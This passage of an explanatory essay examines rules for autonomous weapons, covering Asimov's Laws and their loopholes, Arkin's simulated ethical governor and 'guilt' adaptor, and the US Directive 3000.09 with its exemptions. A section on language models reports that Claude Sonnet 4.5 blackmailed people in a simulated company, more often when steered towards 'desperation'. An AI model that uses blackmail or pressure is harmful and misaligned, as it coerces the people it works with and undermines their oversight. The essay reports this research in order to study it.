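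In later stories Asimov let robots hurt one person to save several. One character explains that robots cannot judge people's talents or usefulness, "so we go by numbers". This would allow a robot to shoot a gunman who was firing into a crowd, but the robot would then have decided to kill and broken the remorse rule. Counting lives would not help the robot judge proportionality, which requires weighing civilian deaths against the military value of a target such as a bridge.

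The First Law also covers inaction. Asimov wrote that he had in mind a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, with the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". On a battlefield, the inaction clause would oblige a robot to protect both armies from each other. The remorse rule has no such clause. A machine that lets a missile through does not break the rule, even if sailors die, because it has not decided to attack anybody.

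"Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) is about what happens without the First Law's inaction clause. Robots keep rescuing people from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain some robots that may not injure humans but need not protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, because it would know that it could catch the weight in time and so letting go would not count as harming the person. It could then leave the weight to fall.

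An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. Launching it need not count as a decision to kill, since the operator can still call off the attack, and then the operator doesn't call it off. The remorse rule should specify whether letting an attack continue counts as deciding on it. If it doesn't, a human on the loop may never have decided anything, but counting it would mean that an operator who was looking at another screen has decided to kill someone.

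Asimov's Laws and the remorse rule differ most when a human orders the killing. Asimov's robot refuses because the First Law overrides the Second, and Clarke notes that this prevents anyone from using the robot as an accomplice to murder. Under the remorse rule, the human's decision makes the killing permissible. This is closer to the golems' rule in Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Going Postal* (2004), which SF Encyclopedia quotes. A golem may not harm a human being "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority". The remorse rule, however, requires the human who decides to have a conscience rather than authority.

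The table applies the First Law and the remorse rule to four examples. A landmine cannot follow a law, so the test is whether a robot that did the same thing would break it.

| Example | First Law | Remorse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Forbids it, because it injures whoever steps on it | Permits it if laying the mine counts as the kill decision; forbids it if someone must judge each victim |
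| Ship's gun shooting down a missile | Permits it, and requires it if the missile threatens the crew | Does not apply, because the target is not a person |
| Remotely piloted drone attacking people | Forbids it; the drone should refuse the pilot's command | Permits it if the pilot is capable of remorse |
| Software that recommends people as targets | Forbids it if recommending a target counts as harming that person | Permits it if whoever approves the target is capable of remorse |

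Asimov's Laws and the rule that machines must not decide to kill come closest to agreeing about an automated gun when it is shooting at missiles. If the target is an aircraft with a crew, the First Law forbids the shot, while the rule requires a human to decide on it. The First Law also forbids attacks by remotely piloted drones, which many opponents of autonomous weapons would accept because a human makes the decision. A treaty based on the First Law would have to ban nearly every robot that armies use to attack people.

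Software that proposes whom to bomb is the hardest case for the First Law, and Asimov wrote about a similar one. In "Evidence" (1946), his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, argues that a robot could serve as a prosecutor without doing harm, because the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, the judge sets the sentence and the executioner carries it out. The same argument would excuse the software. It is a weak argument, because the First Law forbids a robot even to stand by while someone comes to harm, and a robot that wins a death-penalty case actively helps bring about an execution.

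### Loopholes that Asimov wrote himself

*The Naked Sun* (1957) is a murder mystery set on Solaria, a planet with millions of robots. The detective, Elijah Baley, thinks the usual wording of the First Law is misleading. A robot can avoid only the harm it knows about, so the law forbids it to do anything that, *to its knowledge*, will harm a human. Someone could tell a robot to add poison to a person's food without telling it that the substance was poison.

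Baley then imagines a military use, a Solarian warship with a robot brain and no crew or life-support systems. The ship might assume that all other ships were also uncrewed, and it could kill any number of people without knowing they existed. Some drones in the war in Ukraine resemble this ship. They can finish an attack on a vehicle by themselves, and their software follows a shape without any data on who is inside. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks and warships would not rule out Baley's ship either. The crew of an enemy warship are usually lawful targets, but the machine would still be killing people who are not part of its target profile.

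Baley also sees that a criminal could divide a killing among several robots so that none of them could recognise it. One could mix an unlabelled liquid into a jug, and another could serve the jug to a guest. Calvin's courtroom divides a killing in much the same way, except that everyone in it knows what the trial is for. Israel's army divided up targeting in Gaza by having software called Lavender recommend people for officers to approve. A long enough targeting process might involve nobody who knows the whole plan, as Baley's criminal does.

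In *Robots and Empire*, the loophole is the definition of "human". Visitors land on Solaria, which seems to have no people left, and an overseer robot that looks like a woman attacks their captain in apparent violation of the First Law. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, a plot summary by fans, the robot Daneel works out that the overseer counts someone as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, so the attack did not break the law. The captain finds this definition disturbing, and also dangerous for the Solarians, whom their own robots might attack by accident.

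Asimov had used the same trick in *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, where a man from a uniformly tall society persuades a robot that a short visitor isn't human. He drew the general conclusion in *Robots and Empire*, and Clarke quotes the worry that the Laws might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". Whoever writes a target profile has the same power, because the profile determines who counts as a fighter. American signature strikes already relied on a definition like this, though humans applied it.

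These loopholes remain when the law applies to people instead of robots. An officer who approves an attack on a truck without knowing that children are in the back may be as ignorant as the robot with the poison. A staff can divide a killing among its members as easily as among machines. People with working consciences have also persuaded themselves that their enemies were not fully human. All of these people could satisfy a rule that required only the capacity for remorse.

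Clarke also argues that anyone who relied on built-in laws would have to prevent engineers from altering them, or at least detect it when they did. He thinks complex military systems cannot be tested effectively when an enemy is working against them. In Asimov's story "The Machine That Won the War", enemy action has damaged the machine's sources of data, and each of the managers responsible for it has adjusted the data or the processing by intuition without telling the others.

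The Zeroth Law is a larger loophole, and the robots create it themselves. Clarke notes that they adopt it because they think they can handle its difficulties better than anyone else. A human roboticist in the novel objects that one can see an injury to a person, and asks, "Can you point to humanity?" In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, Daneel admits that in practice the robots could never decide what would injure humanity.

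A plain ban on machines deciding to kill would rule out everything Giskard did that cost lives, but the remorse rule might not. Giskard's doubt about whether he was right killed him, a stronger reaction than most human commanders have, and a supporter of the remorse rule would have to explain why that was not remorse. Even if Giskard had a conscience, it did not stop him from condemning Earth to slow poisoning on a guess about the future.

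### The British principles of robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and the other for the arts and humanities, held a retreat to discuss robots in the real world. Participants from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science drafted five principles, which went online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) is the journal version and includes the original commentary.

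The group started from Asimov's Laws but rejected them. It called them "fictional devices" that would not work in practice, since no robot can know every way a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what orders mean. The group added that Asimov's own stories showed how to evade the Laws. Its main objection was that the Laws treat robots as people, when the law should bind the humans who design and use them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, describes the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's three Laws. She recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral danger was people's eagerness to identify with robots. They feared that companies and governments could exploit this by making a robot appear responsible for what humans had done.

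The first principle tells designers not to make robots "solely or primarily" for killing or injuring people, but it allows an exception for national security. In the version for the general public, they should not design robots "as weapons", with the same exception.

The commentary hardly defends the exception. It compares robots to knives, which can spread butter or stab people, and to the guns farmers use on vermin, and it says killing people with such guns is clearly wrong "outside warfare". It then says robots should *never* be designed even principally as weapons, which contradicts the exception. The stated aim is to make robots acceptable as safe in civil society, so the group may have been thinking mostly of homes and hospitals. It was strict about those settings and deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots, such as taser shocks against thieves.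 The principles would stop a company from arming a delivery robot against vandals but would let a government order a robot designed to kill people.

The words "solely or primarily" leave a second gap. A manufacturer could design a drone to carry parcels and sell it to an army that fits it with explosives. The drone's primary purpose was peaceful, so its designers would have complied even if the rule had no exception. The remorse rule does not have this gap, because it concerns who decides to kill rather than what the designers intended.

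Other principles bear on the kill decision, even in wartime. Under the second, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law "as far as is practicable". The fifth requires every robot to have someone legally responsible for it. The group suggested a register like the British one for cars, so that an injured person would know where to start. Such a register would help with the responsibility gap because it would always name a responsible person. It would not resolve Sparrow's doubt that it was fair to punish a person for a choice the machine had made.

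The fourth principle forbids using the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The group was thinking of robot pets and companions, but the same worry applies to a weapon whose maker programs it to apologise.

Critics soon noticed the exception for national security. In his blog post announcing the principles, Winfield (2011), one of the drafters, wrote that he was not completely happy with some of the details, but did not say which. A reader replied that the exception "allows to do anything possible in the use of military robots". That is nearly right, although the second principle still requires some respect for existing law. "National security" is about as hard to identify as Asimov's "humanity", and a government that wants a weapon will usually judge for itself whether its security requires one.

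Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders, challenges the first principle on ethical and legal grounds in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017), which focuses on security and armed conflict. The principle does not mention delegating that decision, so where national security applies, it treats a weapon that selects its own victims the same as one that waits for a pilot's command.

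## A research robot programmed with a measure of guilt

Between 2006 and 2009 the US Army paid for an attempt to design a robot that could make kill decisions lawfully. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the work. He called the result an artificial "conscience" in his final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009). The project was small, with a grant that covered a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of three graduate students and some of an undergraduate's. The robot existed only as a simulated aircraft.

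The robot's conscience has two main parts. The ethical governor blocks unlawful attacks, and the ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot after an attack goes wrong.

### How the governor blocks an attack

The governor takes its name from the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as sitting between the robot's control software and its weapons. In the tests, the control software tried to attack every enemy target it recognised, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.

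The governor works from a list of constraints written in formal logic. Some are prohibitions, which the group took from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (an army's orders about when to use force). Others are obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement. The robot fires only if an attack passes all these checks:

1. A human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military reason to attack.
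2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, the robot can manoeuvre for a better view instead of shooting.
3. No prohibition applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. At least one obligation applies, meaning that the robot's orders require an attack on this kind of target.
5. The attack is proportionate. The software searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for the target's importance, the robot holds its fire.

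In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to kill. The control software ordered an attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which the third check protects. It therefore blocked the attack and reported the reason to the human commander.

In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, because the target was important enough to permit a little civilian harm. People had decided beforehand how much harm was acceptable for a target of a given importance, but the software applied that rule to the taxi.

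The fourth check makes the governor stricter than the law, which lets soldiers kill enemies they have not been ordered to kill. This robot would not have attacked the German enjoying the spring weather at Anzio unless its orders required it to attack every enemy soldier in the area, in which case nothing in the program could have prevented the attack.

### How the adaptor counts guilt

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) gave the robot a way to respond to its mistakes. According to the Moral Machines blog post *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before he settled on guilt. Someone who feels guilty condemns a particular act rather than their whole self, as they would in shame, so guilt points more clearly to what should change. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to model remorse later, but in robots that look after children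 and old people.

Before each attack, the robot forecasts the damage. Afterwards it estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the estimate exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, a number called guilt goes up. Criticism from human operators can also raise this number, which never goes down during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

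The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's group used the same expression for the *amount* of guilt that an attack adds:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*), where *β* = *σ*₁*x*₁ + *σ*₂*x*₂ + *σ*₃*x*₃ + *σ*₄*x*₄ + *τ*

The four *x* terms are friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what that importance allowed. Each *σ* is the weight on one of these terms. In the simulation the weights were infinity, 1, 50 and 25 respectively, so a single friendly casualty would have disarmed the robot at once. An operator's input sets *τ*, and *θ* is a threshold fixed for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

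Each class of weapon switches off at its own level of guilt. That level is lowest for the most destructive weapons, so the robot loses its bombs first and its gun last. When guilt reaches a maximum, all the weapons switch off. The robot can still fly reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission. An operator can override this, but must explicitly take responsibility and submit to an outside review.

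The group tested the adaptor on a simulated helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, on a mission of medium importance with a maximum guilt of 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit, having forecast no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the blast had badly damaged a nearby building. The software rated each error as one step above the forecast, and the group left *θ* and *τ* out of the sum:

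0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than forecast. This raised its guilt to the maximum and disabled its remaining weapons.

The group chose all these numbers arbitrarily and warned against using them on a real mission. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how many civilians it would save. In this run, civilians died in both attacks before the robot lost its last weapon.

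Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot loses its bombs when guilt passes 50. It forecasts no civilian deaths but kills four people, and the software rates this as one step too many. No buildings are damaged, and *θ* and *τ* are zero. The sum in the brackets is 4 × 1 + 1 × 50 = 54. On a mission of low importance, guilt is 54 and the robot loses its bombs, but on a mission of high importance, guilt is 27 and it keeps them. If the robot had forecast the four deaths and the target had been important enough to allow them, its own assessment would have added no guilt.

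The guilt score therefore measures how far an attack departed from expectations more than how bad it was. A robot that routinely predicted heavy damage would be assigned less guilt for the same deaths, although the governor would also block more of its attacks.

### What respondents wanted in a military robot

The project also surveyed opinion. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports 430 usable responses collected online. Of the respondents, 54 per cent had experience in robotics research, only 11 per cent were women, and all had chosen to take part. The researchers also wrote to 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge that the sample does not represent the population.

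It may also understate opposition. Of the 87 people who did not finish, 43 per cent stopped when they reached the questions about when soldiers and robots might use lethal force. Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable.

Even in this group, 56 per cent rejected autonomous robots taking human life, whether in open war or in covert operations. While 85 per cent would accept an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, only 30 per cent would accept one for crowd control.

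Among respondents, 59 per cent thought sympathy would benefit a military robot and 49 per cent thought guilt would, while 75 per cent opposed anger. 59 per cent would also let an autonomous robot refuse an order it found unethical, which would put its judgement above that of the human in command.

Respondents blamed robots less than they blamed any human involved, but 40 per cent still held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. People seem to blame machines quite readily. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the experimenters, judged a game and wrongly told players that they had lost. Afterwards 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable. An army could use this tendency to deflect blame from its officers.

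### Does the guilt variable satisfy the remorse rule?

Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the variable, and that the robot has no internal sense of guilt as a human might. If remorse has to be felt, the robot is incapable of it, and the remorse rule bars it from making kill decisions.

Cogley, a philosopher, is more interested in what guilt does. In people it serves partly to correct errors, because blame from others makes us revise our view of the situations in which we chose badly. He calls the robot equivalent "machine guilt". The robot must be able to represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it rates its possible actions. It does not need to feel pain. Cogley is thinking of future robots that learn from experience, and describes Arkin's software as rudimentary.

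The adaptor barely meets even this standard. It records errors and their seriousness, but it responds by removing weapons. After losing its bombs, the helicopter picked its next target by the same rules as before. Arkin's group planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor, but had not built it. That would be closer to learning from a mistake. Still, Arkin and colleagues reasonably argue that a robot able to stop using weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't.

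A better program could fix that, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks remorse requires *caring* about the wrong. Cogley describes human guilt as subjectively caring about having done wrong, and he does not require this of machines. A remorseful officer who killed four civilians might be troubled even if he had predicted their deaths and the law allowed them. He would want to make amends, and his superior could not override the feeling. With Arkin's adaptor, an accurate forecast prevents the guilt, a mission's importance can halve it, and an operator can override it. An earlier worry was that a manufacturer might turn down a machine's remorse before a difficult mission, and the adaptor has a standard setting for this.

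How much this matters depends on why we want remorse. Machine guilt might work well for preventing repeated mistakes, perhaps better than human guilt, since people often learn the wrong lesson or none. But a variable that changes the robot's behaviour cannot ensure that whoever kills understands what the victim has lost.

Cogley also thinks that machine guilt could close the responsibility gap. He argues that a robot that responds to blame can deserve it, and that we could disable or destroy such a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Sparrow would object that this isn't punishment, because the robot does not suffer. Cogley grants that it may not be punishment in the strict sense but thinks it could achieve the same good ends, such as correcting the offender and showing the enemy that we take their lives seriously. He says that if all we miss is the offender's pain, we should question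 our motives. Using a robot that doesn't suffer would also avoid a problem Scheutz raises in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, that machines with genuine emotions could themselves suffer.

He is right that wanting to hurt the offender is a poor reason to punish anyone. But it is hard to believe that the family of a man shot while surrendering would regard scrapping a drone as justice. Imprisoning a soldier shows that his side takes the killing seriously because it deprives him of years of his life, whereas an army that scraps a drone loses only the price of the drone.

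### Emotion-like states in language models

Arkin's group wrote the guilt variable by hand, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, develop internal states that nobody wrote, and some of these resemble emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) examines a study of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew's team found 171 internal patterns that represent emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation.

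These patterns affect what the model does. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", the rate rose to 72 per cent. Doing the opposite reduced it to zero. Anthropic's researchers call such states "functional emotions" and do not claim the model feels them.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, think that even this goes too far. Fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the model's patterns alter its output but do not reorganise its processing in this way. They would accept that a machine had emotions if its processing did reorganise like this, even if it had no body or conscious feeling.

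*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) offers another explanation of the patterns. Human writing is full of connections between fear, anger, shame and other emotions, so a model that learns to predict it will learn those connections too. Steering then works because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text, whether or not it has any emotions. To show that an emotion belonged to the model, researchers would need to find states that track the model's own history and that human writing could not fully explain.

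Arkin's guilt variable tracks the robot's own history, since it rises because of what that robot did, but it is plainly just a running total. A machine may therefore need to track its own history to have remorse, but that can't be sufficient. The language-model experiments show that an emotion-like state can change how a system behaves, including whether it does something seriously wrong, but not that the system minds having done it. They also show that people with access to a model's internals can turn such a state up or down, so a supporter of the remorse rule would have to trust those people as well as the machine.

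### Could robots obey the law of war better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin doubts that robots will ever behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers. This is his main claim, and it does not depend on programming robots with guilt. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It may have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources faster. Its designers can also leave out fear and anger.

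A robot also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor in the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might discourage them from committing any.

To show how much room there is for improvement, Arkin cites an official survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of American soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants. He also repeats Marshall's unreliable figures on how few riflemen fired. He thinks armies will deploy autonomous weapons anyway, because battles are getting faster and commanders want to risk fewer soldiers. He concludes that someone should work out how to restrain the weapons.

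Kinne and Stojanov, in *Grounding Drones' Ethical Use Reasoning*, ask what evidence there is that machines will be morally superior. Arkin's evidence is mostly about the failings of soldiers, which cannot show how robots would behave. Heller's complaint about imaginary soldiers applies in reverse, because Arkin compares real soldiers with a robot that nobody has built.

The software that robot lacks, which would turn sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", is its hardest part to make. The governor applies its rules to those statements. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually tell fighters from civilians more accurately than people do, but conceded that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor will correctly apply its rules to false information and permit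 the robot to kill him. Better recognition software would make such mistakes rarer, so this is an objection to using the robot too early, not to Arkin's long-term claim.

Kinne and Stojanov also question whether it helps to frame the ethics around conventional war between states. In the governor's tests, commanders had marked out the kill zones and the software had already recognised the enemy. When fighters wear no uniforms and live among civilians, most of the difficulty is in recognising them, which has to happen before the governor has anything to check.

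Even a governor that worked perfectly would not be a reason to remove the human. An army could fit it to a remotely piloted drone, so that an attack required both a pilot who wanted to fire and software that found no violation. Arkin's final report lists warning commanders about the ethical consequences of their actions as one of the project's aims. A combined system would be slower than an autonomous one and would need a radio link, but it could stop many of the crimes that worry Arkin without letting a machine decide to kill. Someone who prefers the autonomous version has to argue that the pilot's veto would do more harm than good, or that the extra speed justifies removing it.

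Robots that obeyed the law in every attack might also lead to more attacks. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 69 per cent of respondents thought wars would be easier to start if armies used robots. The governor cannot prevent this, since it checks how a robot fights and not whether the war should have begun.

Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, a news article about the project, said it was unclear whether the US Defense Department would ever use Arkin's system. The department's research agency, DARPA, has since paid him to help grade weapons instead. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scoring method that they are developing with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They plan to run a weapon through many simulated versions of a mission, such as the convoy beside the hospital. A score of 0 means that the proposed use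 is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. Added letters give credit for going beyond the law, for example by fighting honourably or deliberately reducing harm to civilians, but none of the proposed letters is for guilt.

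## The United States' policy on autonomous weapons and its exceptions

Any autonomous weapon that the US armed forces develop must comply with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive sets out how officials should test and approve autonomous weapons. US policy prohibits neither developing nor using them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). People often misunderstand the directive. Someone who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the department was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many of its own staff thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

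### Has anyone replaced it?

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to rely on.

The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and clear accountability. It does not specify which rules to change. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that hasty changes could lead to more civilian deaths and more friendly fire against American and allied troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*)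 that he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Whoever orders its use must follow the law of war.

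The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, who must exercise it, or how soon before the attack. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Research Service adds that humans can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

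A commander who sends a drone to search a valley for armoured vehicles could therefore satisfy the requirement before take-off, by choosing the valley, the hours and the target profile. No human would have to look at the vehicle the drone attacks. This falls well short of Asaro's demand for human judgement in every case. It also leaves Sari's problem unsolved, because nobody can verify a target that the drone has not yet found.

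Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase, and it allows for weapons that attack without further input from an operator. Perhaps the official meant only that a human switches the weapon on, but most people would take this to mean that a human approves each attack.

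The directive also accepts some risk. Developers must minimise failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as eliminating the risk by forgoing all attacks.

### The homing missile and the group of tanks

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, and its definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon at the end of its flight.

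Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's extra review by senior officials. For example, a pilot might pick out a column of six enemy tanks and fire a missile whose seeker switches on only near the tanks. The seeker's software then locks on to one of the six, which determines which crew will die. Under the directive the missile is still semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose the column.

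The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. This rules out the argument, which Sari anticipated, that a human who chooses a category of target has done the selecting. If the pilot fired the same missile at an empty road in case tanks turned up, the missile would be an autonomous weapon.

The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. It is enough for the crew to follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on, even if the seeker cannot tell the chosen column from other tanks.

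Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that US policy doesn't clearly settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, since the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. Tan adds that it is also unclear whether the commander is responsible if the drones then attack unlawfully. The Pentagon could fix this by requiring a new human decision whenever a group breaks up, but that would need a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

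The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software that recommends people as targets could therefore fall outside it if the Pentagon did not count the software as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it should count as a weapon system.

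### The senior review and the waiver

Weapons that do not fit an exemption need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

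The officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that it takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon enters service, they also check the test results, the training and the controls. If the software, the mission or the intended targets change substantially, the review starts again. If the officials refuse approval, the military may not develop or field the weapon. But the policy doesn't require them to refuse any kind of weapon, so they could approve a machine that seeks out and attacks soldiers without supervision.

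It is hard to tell how well the review works, because there is no public evidence that anyone has used it. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered a full review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again later in 2023, a spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon.

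This could have an innocent explanation. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or staff had not tried because they thought the directive was a ban. Project managers may also have designed or labelled their weapons to fit the exemptions. The directive requires them to document, but not publish, their reasons for claiming an exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The general requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone has met them. The need for a new weapon is usually most urgent during a war, so the military could skip the review just before using the weapon on people.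 The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

### Guns that defend and weapons that spare people

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from senior review, all of them for use against "materiel", or equipment.

A ship's gun like the Phalanx is the standard example of the exemption for defence. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must protect a crewed vehicle or an occupied base against an attack that is very fast or comes from many directions at once. But the directive does not limit "materiel" targets to unoccupied equipment, so the exemption seems to cover a gun that fires on attacking speedboats and kills their crews.

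Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack on them is neither fast nor large. Read literally, it would let the military skip senior review when developing a weapon that escorts surveillance drones over enemy territory and destroys the anti-aircraft vehicles that threaten them, killing people to protect uncrewed aircraft. A Pentagon lawyer might read the exemption more narrowly, but the text does not require that.

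The last exemption is for non-lethal weapons that use no physical impact or explosion, such as a jammer that finds hostile drones and cuts their radio links. These weapons do not even need supervision. This exemption is the least worrying because disabling a drone with nobody aboard involves no decision to kill, though the drone could still fall on someone. If a similar device disabled the controls of a crewed helicopter, people would probably die, and it would be misleading to call the force non-lethal.

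### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is much older than the directive, but a battery protecting troops from incoming missiles is close to what the exemption for defence describes, because its intended targets are equipment and its operators supervise it with very little time to respond.

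On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The crew had about a minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence. The descending Tornado fitted the software's criteria, which were very broad because they described anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. They could not check with their headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.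 The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who annotated the new version of the directive in *Noteworthy* (2023) and led the group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in his book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system fired because it was in automatic mode.

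A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This might suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The electronic identification also worked badly, and the batteries had poor links to the rest of the air defences. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

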